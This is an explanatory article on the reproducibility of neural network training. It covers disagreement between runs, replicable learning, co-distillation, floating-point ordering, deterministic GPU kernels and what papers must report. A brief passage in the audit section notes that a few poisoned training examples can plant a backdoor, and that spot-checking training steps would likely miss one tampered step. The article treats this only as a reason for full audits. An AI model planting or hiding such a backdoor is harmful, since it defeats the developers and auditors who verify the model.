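Scaling studies often find that the lowest error, R(n), approaches a limit, with the excess over that limit shrinking like n^−γ. The gap R(n) − R(2n) then shrinks at the same rate, which may help explain why larger models agree more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a slow decline in disagreement of the same form in language models, although they measured disagreement differently.

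If squared errors lie between 0 and 1, the curve of error against network size must be nearly flat somewhere. For any α > 0, there is a size n of at most 2^(1/α) at which doubling the network lowers the error by no more than α. This upper bound is about 1,000 units for α = 0.1 but about 10^30 for α = 0.01, so in practice one has to measure the curve.

The hardest condition to meet is that ε be small. Each network must be nearly as good as the best network of its size with any wiring, which is usually impossible to check for a large network trained by gradient descent. A flat training curve doesn't show that ε is small, because the theorem concerns the effect of size, not training time. If both runs stall at an error of 0.150 in the example above, ε is 0.05 and the bound rises to 0.208, which allows typical differences of 0.46.

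The bound is also an average over familiar data, so it allows large differences on rare inputs and doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. Even when D is small, runs can give different labels to items where the top two answers are nearly tied.

The same argument works for some other methods, including stacking, which trains k models separately and then finds the weighted combination of their predictions with the lowest error. Two stacked predictors with independently trained models have an expected D of at most 4 · (R_k − R_2k), where R_k is the expected error with k models. This bound holds even if the individual models aren't near-optimal. It suggests doubling k until the error on held-out data barely falls.

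The error can still be high when the curve is flat. If only one model in a million is accurate, stacking a hundred models will give about the same high error as stacking two hundred, and the resulting predictors will agree on wrong answers.

### Demanding exactly the same model

A stricter approach is to design the learning algorithm so that it returns exactly the same model from different data. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, require that

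Pr[ A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ] ≥ 1 − ρ

Here A is the algorithm, S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same source, and r is the algorithm's internal randomness, which both runs share. They first called this property reproducibility, then renamed it replicability to match ACM's definitions.

The basic tool is rounding with a random offset. Suppose two runs use different samples to estimate what share of people hold an opinion, and they get 0.548 and 0.552. Ordinary rounding to one decimal place gives 0.5 and 0.6. Instead, both runs can divide the scale into intervals of width 0.1, starting from the same random offset, and return the midpoint of the interval that contains their estimate. The results differ only if a boundary falls between 0.548 and 0.552, which has a probability of 0.004/0.1, or 4%.

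Halving the probability that two runs disagree, without widening the intervals, requires estimates that are twice as close together and therefore about four times as much data. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that, for this kind of estimate, keeping that probability below ρ multiplies the data needed by about 1/ρ², or roughly 400 for ρ = 0.05, and that no algorithm can do much better.

The runs must share their randomness, because if each used its own offset, the midpoints would almost never match. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, show that for many tasks, algorithms that don't share randomness can't bring the probability of identical outputs arbitrarily close to 1, while replicable algorithms, which share it, can. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) explains that the shared randomness corresponds to a random seed,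 so sharing it is easy in practice.

A shared seed doesn't make ordinary network training replicable, because new data change the gradients from the first step and nothing in the procedure rounds the difference away. According to Eaton and colleagues, algorithms designed to be replicable often need far more data and computation than standard ones, and some learnable tasks have no replicable algorithm. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) requires only that runs agree on most inputs. The amount of data needed then grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. However, for the version that uses a finite amount of shared randomness, halving the permitted error can multiply the paper's bound by up to 128.

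### Width and the choice of optimiser

Wider networks usually agree more. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared how trained networks classify blends of CIFAR-10 pictures. They took three training pictures at a time, formed 2,500 blends from the plane through them, and measured the share that two networks put in the same class. Averaged over 500 triples, this share was higher for wider convolutional networks, and the widest one had the highest share of all.

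However, agreement doesn't rise steadily with width. When 20% of the training labels were deliberately wrong, very narrow and very wide versions of ResNet-18 both agreed well across runs. At about a sixth of the standard width, the network was just large enough to fit most of the training labels, including wrong ones, and its classes broke up into many small regions that differed from run to run.

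Wider networks also tend to be more accurate, so repeated runs can disagree on fewer examples. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) made a network 1.5 times as wide and trained it 1.5 times as long. The estimated spread in true accuracy between runs fell from 0.037 to 0.020 percentage points. Doubling the training time alone lowered it to 0.025 points, so the separate effect of width is unclear.

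The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how closely runs agree. Somepalli and colleagues compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They also tested adding sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights where small changes keep the loss low. For ResNet-18, agreement on the blends was 79.8% with Adam, 83.7% with SGD and 87.2% with SGD plus SAM. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 93.0% to 95.7%.

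Adding SAM to SGD raised agreement in all four networks tested, though by only 0.06 points in a vision transformer. SAM needs two gradient computations per step instead of one. Adam's runs agreed slightly more than SGD's in two of the four networks, so SGD had no consistent advantage.

### Reducing disagreement between seeds

The most direct way to reduce disagreement is to average the predictions of several networks. Suppose each run's prediction is the average over all possible runs plus a random deviation with variance v. The expected squared difference is then 2v between two single runs and 2v/K between two ensembles of K networks. However, an ensemble takes K times as much computation to train and use.

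Distillation avoids the extra cost of use by training one network to imitate the ensemble's probabilities. Co-distillation also avoids the separate second stage, because it trains two networks together and penalises differences between their predictions:

loss = L(w₁) + L(w₂) + β · average of [ KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁) ]

Here L is the usual loss, p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. After training, one keeps either network and discards the other.

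*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* combines co-distillation with a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the answers. A network's margin is the gap between its two highest probabilities. Two networks can choose different answers only if the differences between their probabilities, summed over all answers, exceed the smaller of their margins. The entropy penalty widens the margins, and co-distillation shrinks the differences.

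The table gives disagreement rates between independent training runs, averaged over ten runs per method. Co-distillation trains networks in pairs, so the networks compared for that method come from different pairs.

| Method | Training cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 5.72% | 26.77% | 15.22% |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 5.59% | 26.55% | 14.92% |
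| Distilling an ensemble of two | 3× | 4.47% | 18.86% | 12.92% |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 4.29% | 17.70% | 11.45% |
| Co-distillation with entropy penalty | 2× | 4.21% | 17.09% | 11.05% |

Co-distillation reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. It did slightly better than distilling an ensemble and used less compute. The entropy penalty alone had little effect.

Better accuracy explains only part of the increase in agreement from co-distillation. On CIFAR-100, the error rate fell by about an eighth, from 26.7% to 23.4%, while disagreement fell by a third. With ordinary training, the disagreement and error rates were almost equal, as Jiang and colleagues would predict for calibrated runs. After co-distillation, disagreement was well below the error rate, so the runs shared more of their mistakes.

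Weight decay also reduces disagreement between runs, but seems to do so mainly because the networks make fewer errors. On CIFAR-10, it lowered disagreement from 8.40% to 5.72% and the error rate from 8.38% to 6.03%.

Another option is to change the activation function. *Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020) identifies ReLU as a major cause of differences in predictions and proposes a smooth replacement, SmeLU, which rounds off the kink at zero:

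- SmeLU(x) = 0 if x ≤ −β
- SmeLU(x) = (x + β)² / (4β) if x lies between −β and β
- SmeLU(x) = x if x ≥ β

In this formula, β is half the width of the curved part. ReLU's kinks make the loss surface rough, with many separate minima in which runs can settle. A larger β gives a smoother surface with fewer minima. SmeLU takes little compute, and the paper reports substantially better trade-offs between accuracy and agreement than with ReLU. But *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022), a later paper on the same function, finds that the benefit disappears if runs start from very different weights or shuffle their data too much.

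Training runs that begin from the same existing model are similar from the start. A shared pretrained model usually works better than shared random weights, from which two runs can diverge because of a one-bit difference. For example, in experiments by Chang and colleagues, models built on the same pretraining run refused nearly the same prompts.

This approach saves computation, but the new model may repeat the old one's mistakes, and another team can't use the approach without the old weights. If the new model needs a different architecture, developers can instead train it to imitate the old model's outputs, a method called distillation. Somepalli and colleagues found that distillation nearly always brought a network closer to its teacher, the model it imitates, than ordinary training from the same initial weights did.

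### When the training data change too

Many developers retrain a model because they have new data, so the old and new runs differ in more than their seeds. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) measured the resulting disagreement on nine chemistry and materials science data sets, each with 304 to 4,658 training examples. They imitated new data by bootstrapping, which draws as many examples as the original set contains but allows repeats. Each resample includes about 63% of the original examples.

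Networks trained on different resamples differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but their predictions differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test items. On data sets with one much rarer class, predictions for that class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common class.

Methods designed for seed-only disagreement may not help here. If f(S, r) is the prediction after training on sample S with seed r, its variance has two parts:

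Var(f) = average over S of Var_r(f) + Var_S(average of f over r)

The first term is the variation between seeds on one sample. The second is the variation between samples that would remain after averaging over every possible seed. Averaging K networks trained on the same sample divides the first term by K but leaves the second unchanged.

Prastalo and Jablonka therefore tested methods that vary the data as well. Bagging trains each member of an ensemble on its own resample. Their new method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks on separate resamples with a co-distillation penalty, then averages their predictions. They compared both methods with deep ensembles, which train all members on one resample, and with stochastic weight averaging, which averages one network's weights over the second half of training. The table shows disagreement rates on four of the data sets for one train-test split.

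| Method | Liver injury (DILI) | Enzyme inhibition (BACE) | Heat stability (MOF-thermal) | Mutation risk (AMES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 16.8% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Weight averaging | 17.3% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 15.1% |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 17.0% | 15.8% | 17.2% | 14.6% |
| Bagging, 2 networks | 12.8% | 13.4% | 16.0% | 11.2% |
| Bagging, 5 networks | 8.4% | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.0% |
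| Twin-bootstrap | 14.1% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 6.9% |

Deep ensembles and weight averaging clearly helped on only one of the nine data sets, MOF-thermal. Weight averaging takes almost no extra computation, but it only smooths out changes in the weights late in a single run, so it can't remove a difference that the data caused. Changing the weight decay strength had no detectable effect on the three data sets where Prastalo and Jablonka tried it.

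Bagging with five networks cut disagreement by 40% to 54% on every data set without lowering accuracy, but used five times the computation. Twin-bootstrap cut disagreement by a median of 65% and used twice the computation, but accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average and by 7.1 points on MOF-thermal. When the strength of Twin-bootstrap's penalty was set to the value chosen for small networks, the accuracy of a pretrained image network fell by 26 points, although a weaker penalty avoided this.

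Part of the advantage of bagging and twin-bootstrap comes from the design of the test. Each single network or deep ensemble was trained on one resample, which contained about 63% of the available examples. Five resamples together cover about 99%, so two bagged ensembles draw on nearly the same examples. If a laboratory collected a new data set, bagging would resample within each set and the difference between the two sets would remain, so the reductions in disagreement could be smaller.

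The best method therefore depends on what changes between runs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, changing only the initial weights caused almost as much disagreement as changing the training data, so averaging over seeds should help there. Averaging over seeds helped little on most of the small chemistry data sets, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the seed.

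### The price of agreement

Runs can also agree more closely while becoming less well calibrated, since calibrated runs that make errors must disagree on some items. Jordan demonstrated this with test-time augmentation, which runs one trained network on several altered copies of a picture and averages the results. The copies were mirrored or shifted by one pixel, making six versions in all, so each prediction took six times the computation. The table compares results over 10,000 training runs per setting.

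| | One copy | Six copies averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 93.25% | 94.01% |
| Standard deviation of test accuracy | 0.157 points | 0.128 points |
| Calibration error | 0.0312 | 0.0533 |

Averaging made the network more accurate and its score more stable, but raised the calibration error by about 70%. Longer training and a wider network showed the same pattern. If the variance of the score had stayed proportional to the error rate, the gain in accuracy would have lowered the standard deviation only to about 0.148 points. The rest of the drop must come from runs agreeing more often than expected from their accuracy.

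The entropy penalty harms calibration in another sense, by making each network overconfident. On ImageNet, the penalty raised the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points. Co-distillation lowered this gap to 2.4 points, so reducing disagreement doesn't have to make individual networks overconfident.

Disagreement between runs can also warn that an answer is doubtful. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained a network once and ranked the test items by how much the two networks' predictions differed. Reviewing the top 30% of items would have caught 48% to 83% of the changes of answer across ten retrainings, depending on the data set. A method that makes every run give the same wrong answer removes this warning.

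Finally, networks that agree more have less to gain from being combined. Rearranging the midpoint identity gives

MSE_avg = (MSE₁ + MSE₂)/2 − D/4

If two networks each have an error of 0.10 and their D is 0.02, averaging their predictions gives an error of 0.095. If training reduces D to 0.004 without making either network more accurate, the error of the average rises to 0.099.

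## Can a training run be repeated bit for bit?

Yes, but fixing the random seed isn't enough, because the seed doesn't control the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of this on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks trained with the same seed on the same kind of GPU disagreed on 14.68% of test images, compared with 14.89% for networks trained with deterministic arithmetic but different seeds.

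### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

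The effect is usually far smaller. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a million 64-bit numbers in two different orders gave totals that differed by less than 10⁻¹². But training can magnify even a one-bit difference until two networks disagree on many inputs.

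A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. Several things can change the order in which it combines them.

Atomic operations are one reason repeated runs differ. An atomic addition lets many processors add to a shared total without overwriting one another, but they add in the order they finish, which can change from run to run. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network on a graph of scientific papers 1,000 times, with one atomic operation as the only source of variation. After ten epochs, all 1,000 had different weights, although their losses were similar.

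Kernel selection can also make repeated runs differ. A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, and a library often has several kernels for the same operation. The cuDNN library can time them at the start of a run and keep the fastest. Because the timings are noisy, it may choose a different kernel in the next run, one that adds numbers in a different order.

Batch size can also change the result. When a matrix multiplication has only a few rows, a library may split each long sum into pieces to use the whole GPU, a technique called split-K. The same example can then give slightly different results in a batch of 8 and a batch of 64. A kernel is batch-invariant if an example's result never depends on the batch size. Training normally repeats the same batch sizes, so the problem is worse for online services, where batch size depends on how many people are using the model. Willison (2025) quotes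 an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that such services give different answers to the same prompt mainly because batch sizes vary, rather than because of atomic additions.

The number of devices also changes how the terms of a sum are grouped. One GPU might add eight terms from left to right, while two GPUs add four terms each and combine the totals. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the number of GPUs moved a language model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by over 4%. Adding devices can also change the order of the training data, because many data loaders divide the examples among the devices before forming batches.

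Even on deterministic hardware, the order of the training data within a batch can affect the result. Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design, and in Zhuang and colleagues' tests, TPU runs with a fixed seed had no variation in accuracy. The team then put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into one batch and changed only their order within it. In exact arithmetic, this would not change the gradient, but the trained networks made different predictions.

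### A procedure for one machine

The first four steps below draw on PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official guidance for a widely used library for training networks.

1. Seed every random number generator. Python, the numerical library NumPy and PyTorch each have their own, and some programs create further generators that need separate seeds.
2. Fix the data loading. Parallel worker processes often load and alter the examples, so each worker needs a fixed seed, and the number of workers should stay the same.
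3. Select deterministic operations. One PyTorch setting switches to deterministic versions where they exist and stops the program with an error at operations known to have none. A separate setting turns off cuDNN's timing trials.
4. Keep the software and hardware the same, including the library versions, the GPU driver, the GPU model and the number of GPUs.
5. Save the whole state of the run at each checkpoint. A resumed run needs the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of every generator and the position in the data.
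6. Run the procedure twice and compare checksums of the weights. A checksum is a short fingerprint of a file that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does. With a checksum every 100 steps, the first mismatch narrows the search for the cause to 100 steps.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues save how many documents the run has used from each source, how many times it has passed through each source, the state of the generator that mixes the sources, and any text left over for the next training example. Without that text, every later example would start in a different place.

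PyTorch's developers don't guarantee identical results across releases, platforms or even individual changes to PyTorch's code. Results may also differ between a CPU and a GPU when the random seeds are the same. They only suggest ways to limit the sources of variation on one platform, device and release.

The checksum test is necessary because a run can finish without an error and still be unrepeatable. For example, PyTorch's fast attention kernels are deterministic in the forward pass, which computes the network's output, but by default not in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The strict deterministic setting makes two of these kernels deterministic and disables a third. In a more lenient mode, PyTorch prints one warning and keeps using the non-deterministic versions. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also concluded that PyTorch's list of deterministic functions might be incomplete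 or incorrect, because they got an error when they requested a deterministic version of one operation.

As an alternative to fixed seeds, Chen and colleagues developed a tool that records the random values a run obtains from the operating system and replays them in the next run. The first run can therefore be as random as usual, which is what the practitioners they had interviewed at Huawei wanted. Together with patches for non-deterministic GPU operations, the method exactly reproduced the results of six open-source models and one commercial model.

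### What determinism costs

The most quoted figure for how much determinism slows training is Zhuang and colleagues' "overhead up to 746%". The percentage is the total GPU time, with ordinary training set at 100%, so the slowest case took about 7.5 times as long as usual, not the 8.5 times that "overhead" suggests. It was an extreme case, a small test network with unusually large filters (the grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across a picture) on an old GPU.

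| Network | GPU | GPU time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | V100 | 1.01 |
| VGG-19 | V100 | 1.85 |
| Test network, 7×7 filters | T4 | 1.96 |
| Test network, 7×7 filters | V100 | 2.41 |
| Test network, 7×7 filters | P100 | 7.46 |

Deterministic mode is slower mainly because it allows fewer kernels. These measurements cover single GPUs and software from around 2021, so they are weak evidence about large training runs today.

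The slowdown also depends on the operation. For a plain sum, Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that a deterministic method was only 0.2% slower than the fastest non-deterministic one on one NVIDIA GPU and 7.8% slower on a newer one. On an AMD GPU, the fastest method was deterministic. But their graph network took 0.48 seconds to train with a deterministic operation and 0.18 seconds with a non-deterministic one.

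In language models, the main difficulty is the backward pass of attention. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same backward pass ten times with deterministic mode off. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every token could attend to every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when tokens could attend only to earlier ones. Deterministic mode reduced the deviation to zero, but it can reduce the backward pass's throughput by up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3, a popular attention program.

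Much of this loss is waiting time. Several processors contribute to each gradient and must add their parts in a fixed order. If they all start with the same gradient, most have to wait. One of DASH's schedules starts each processor on a different gradient. With four processors and four gradients, the first processor works through gradients 1, 2, 3, 4, the second through 2, 3, 4, 1, and so on. At any moment each processor is adding to a different gradient, so none has to wait, and the order of additions to each gradient stays fixed. DASH made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Over a whole transformer block, which includes much other work, the average gain was about 5%.

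DeepSeek (2026) built deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for its V4 language models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The kernels are meant to give bitwise identical results across pretraining, post-training and inference. In the backward pass of attention, each processor adds into its own buffer, and a final step sums the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix library with its own and avoided split-K in most cases. It describes the performance overhead as minimal and reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major cases. Determinism can therefore be practical even for very large models, at least for a company that can write its own kernels.

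Others may soon get some of this from standard tools. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified compiler that computes every sum as a balanced tree, adding neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on. On two recent GPUs, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the order of addition was unconstrained. Yang and colleagues also built a checker that can prove that two compiled kernels return the same bits, which lets software search for the fastest kernel without changing the results.

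### The same bits on different hardware

A run that repeats exactly on one GPU can give different bits on another. Exact repetition requires a fixed order of addition, but that isn't enough, because chips also round at different points. Some compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round the product and then round again after adding c. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61 is −0.0012 with one rounding but 0 with two, because the product 5.6088 is first rounded to 5.61.

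Chips also differ in how they treat extremely small numbers, and the same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Donaghy and colleagues' software library, RepOps, imposes one convention for each of these. It always rounds the product separately, and it turns extremely small numbers into zero because Apple's chips do. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides up the work. The training data also come in a fixed order, however many machines share them.

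Another library, RepDL, takes a similar approach. According to Yang and colleagues, it keeps training and inference identical across machines by enforcing correct rounding and a fixed order of operations. Correct rounding means that every operation returns the representable number closest to the exact answer, so two chips get the same result from the same inputs.

This portability can add substantial overhead. *Verde* (2025) reports that an earlier version of RepOps had an overhead of around 200% for small matrices and 300% for training a small language model on some machines. That version also worked on only one GPU at a time, a limit that OPEN-1B overcame by fixing the order in which GPUs combine their gradients. Newer projects have narrower aims. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtained identical outputs from a language model's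 linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and *CertiSum* (2026) addresses training in a four-bit number format.

### When two programs must agree during training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one program, the sampling engine, writes the answers and another, the training engine, updates the weights. Both compute the probability of every token. These probabilities should be equal when the weights are the same, but they can differ because the two programs split the work differently and so add numbers in different orders.

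Let δ be the training engine's log-probability for a token minus the sampling engine's. The ratio of the two probabilities for a whole answer is

e^(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

If δ averages −0.001 over 3,000 tokens, the ratio is e⁻³, or about 0.05, so the training engine gives the answer a probability about 20 times lower than the sampling engine did. The differences don't fully cancel out, because the sampling engine more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the training engine does.

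Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, found that the typical difference per token was 65% to 96% as large as the change from one training step. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. With ordinary engines, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 34.3% to 2.2% after about step 220. A run with a standard correction for the mismatch also collapsed, while the run with matching bits kept improving. They ran each version only once, so the comparison doesn't show how often training would collapse with other seeds.

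One way to match the bits is to make both engines add in the same order. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed tree. For eight terms it is

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can compute the whole tree, two can compute half each, and four can compute one pair each, and the roundings are the same in every case. This eliminated the difference between the two engines' probabilities, but each engine must then run without some of the settings that make it fast. Zhu and colleagues measured this system's operations at no more than 36% of normal speed, and they report that a fixed order can reduce training throughput by up to 91% in other systems.

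Their own system, UniMatch, lets each engine keep its settings. Where possible, it divides the work so that each GPU computes complete results, which leaves no partial sums to add afterwards. Elsewhere, it converts the partial sums to whole numbers before adding them. For example, 0.123, 0.456 and 0.789 become 123, 456 and 789, which add up to 1,368 in any order. The conversion loses some precision, but the loss is the same every time. Training steps took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as with the ordinary engines.

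### What a bit-for-bit repeat can establish

Determinism makes debugging much easier. If the loss jumps at step 40,000, engineers can return to the last checkpoint before the jump, replay it as often as they like and inspect the numbers that led to it. Determinism also helps them check code changes. If a change should only affect speed but the checksums differ afterwards, it has changed the computation as well.

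When reruns match bit for bit, auditors can also check training step by step, as in the audit of OPEN-1B. Each verified step connects two recorded states, so the auditors can together confirm the path from the initial weights to the final ones.

The audit has to be nearly complete, because a few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If a developer tampered with one step out of 100,000, auditors who checked 1,000 steps at random would miss it 99% of the time.

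In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) compares repeating a training run bit for bit to reproducible builds in free software, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program. A mismatch shows that someone has altered the program or the machine that built it. Hatta argues that this check matters even more for AI models, because no one can find hidden behaviour by reading a trillion weights.

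However, a bit-for-bit match shows only that the declared data, code and seed produce the published weights. If the code has a mistake, the repeated run has it too. A developer could also train 50 models with different seeds and publish only the best one, and that run would pass the audit.

Making training deterministic also does not make a result hold for other seeds. When Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and changed only the seed, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, the same as when the arithmetic varied too. Results can vary much more for part of the data. When they trained networks on photographs of celebrities, with all sources of randomness active, the share of positive cases missed varied 4.6 times as much among men, who had few positive examples, as over the whole data set.

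Using the same seed for two methods doesn't make their comparison fair. Changing a single bit can separate two runs about as much as changing the seed does, so almost any difference between the methods will too, and one may do better only by chance. Researchers can make every run repeatable and still measure the effect of chance by training each method with several recorded seeds.

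## What must be reported so that others can repeat the result?

How much a paper must report depends on how closely others should be able to match its result. Another team can often reach the same conclusion without the random seeds, but to reproduce the result bit for bit, it needs the seeds, the library versions and the GPU model.

### What to report and why

The last column gives the least demanding level of sameness that another team can't reliably reach, or can't check, without the item.

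| Item | What to state | Reason | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data version and splits | version, file checksum, list of items in each split | a new split changes both what the network learns and what the test measures | same score |
| Preprocessing | every change to the inputs, in order, and the data used to compute any averages | averages that include test data leak information about the test set | same score |
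| Architecture | layer types and sizes, activation functions, number of parameters | the parameter count exposes many misreadings | same score |
| Initialisation | the distribution for each kind of layer, or the exact pretrained weights | fine-tuned networks keep much of the pretrained network's behaviour | same score |
| Optimiser and schedule | all settings, and the learning rate at every step | the same loss can hide different stages of training | same score |
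| Batch size | examples per update, across all devices | it sets the noise in each update and the number of updates per epoch | same score |
| Stopping rule | quantity watched, interval between checks, patience, maximum length, checkpoint kept | runs can otherwise end at different stages | same score |
| Seeds | every value, and what it controls | a new seed gives a different network | same bits |
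| Number of runs | planned, finished, failed and excluded | leaving out failed runs hides instability | same conclusion |
| Tuning budget | settings tried for each method, and how the team chose among them | more tries give a method more chances to win by luck | same conclusion |
| Software and hardware | versions, GPU model and number, deterministic settings | these change the rounding | same bits |
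| Released weights | a file and checksum for each network | others can test the network on new inputs | same function |
| Released predictions | each run's answer to each test item | others can compute disagreement rates and redo the statistics | same predictions |

Papers that report "early stopping on validation accuracy" should also state whether accuracy was used to end the run, choose the checkpoint or both. Apicella and colleagues found that the best criterion for one of these purposes can be the worst for the other.

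A reported seed may not control the run, so *Toward improving reproducibility in neuroimaging deep learning studies* recommends comparing the weights of repeated runs both after initialisation and after training.

### A complete record for one small experiment

This hypothetical experiment tests whether label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident, improves accuracy on CIFAR-10. Method A is ordinary training, and method B adds label smoothing.

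| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10, Python version, checksum in the code release; 45,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test pictures; released list of the items in each split |
| Preprocessing | subtract the mean of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the 45,000 training pictures; in training only, pad by 4 pixels, crop at random to 32×32, flip with probability 0.5 |
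| Architecture | ResNet-18 with a 3×3 first convolution and no initial pooling; ReLU; 11,173,962 parameters |
| Initialisation | Kaiming normal for convolutions, PyTorch default for the last layer; normalisation scales 1 and shifts 0 |
| Optimiser | SGD with Nesterov momentum 0.9; weight decay 0.0005 on all parameters |
| Schedule | learning rate rises linearly from 0 to 0.1 over 5 epochs, then follows a cosine curve to 0 at epoch 100; updated every step |
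| Batch size | 128 on one GPU; last incomplete batch dropped, giving 351 steps per epoch |
| Stopping rule | fixed length of 100 epochs (35,100 steps); validation accuracy logged every epoch but not used to stop; final weights kept |
| Seeds | 1 to 36 for each method; each seed sets the initial weights, data order and augmentation |
| Runs | 72 planned and finished; 2 more crashed (method B, seeds 9 and 23, machine failure) and restarted from step 0 with the same seeds; none excluded |
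| Tuning | 3 learning rates × 2 weight decays for each method, one run each with seed 100; highest final validation accuracy wins; smoothing fixed at 0.1 |
| Software | PyTorch 2.8.0; every other version in a released lock file; deterministic mode on |
| Hardware | one NVIDIA A100 (40 GB) per run; 25 minutes per run; about 36 GPU-hours in all, including tuning and crashes |
| Result | A: 95.00%, B: 95.12%; standard deviation between runs 0.15 points for both; gain 0.12 points, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.19 |
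| Released | code, one command per result, weights and test predictions of all 72 networks |
| Expected match | same bits on the same hardware and software; with 36 new seeds, each mean within 0.07 points about 95% of the time |

An early-stopping rule might read: "Compute the validation loss after every epoch. Stop after 20 epochs without a new minimum, or at epoch 200. Keep the weights with the lowest validation loss, and the earliest if there is a tie."

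### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of σ = 0.15 points between runs, about what Jordan measured for fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, and one method is better by 0.1 points on average. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is

SE = σ · √(2/n)

A common rule is to accept a gain once it exceeds two standard errors. For a gain of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs of each method, setting 0.1 = 2 · 0.15 · √(2/n) gives n = 18 runs per method.

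Eighteen runs are still too few for a reliable experiment. The true gain then lies exactly at the threshold, so the measured gain falls short about half the time. To detect the gain with 80% probability (a power of 80%), it must be about 2.84 standard errors, which takes about 36 runs per method. For a gain of d, the general formulas are

- runs per method for two standard errors: 8σ²/d²
- runs per method for 80% power: about 16σ²/d²

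Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of runs. The table shows what smaller experiments can detect when σ is 0.15 points.

| Runs per method | Two standard errors | True gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 points | 0.35 points |
| 5 | 0.19 points | 0.27 points |
| 10 | 0.13 points | 0.19 points |
| 18 | 0.10 points | 0.14 points |
| 36 | 0.07 points | 0.10 points |

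These figures assume that σ is known. Researchers who estimate it from three runs per method need a gain of about 2.8 standard errors (0.34 points) instead of two. They should also fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the gain passes the threshold produces more false positives.

More seeds can't make up for a small test set. If the test pictures happen to suit one method, even the average of a thousand runs will favour that method. Bouthillier and colleagues, in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), therefore recommend varying as many sources of random variation as possible, including the split into training and test data. Ideally, one would also repeat the hyperparameter search for every run. They found that tuning once and varying everything else came closer to this ideal than varying fewer sources, and took about a fiftieth of the computation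 that the ideal requires.

They also propose a different measure of success, the probability that method B beats method A in a single pair of runs. They suggest 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. If γ is the probability one wants to detect and both kinds of error have a 5% chance, the number of pairs is

N = ( (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 · (γ − 0.5)) )²

For γ = 0.75 this gives 29 pairs, and for γ = 0.6 it gives about 180.

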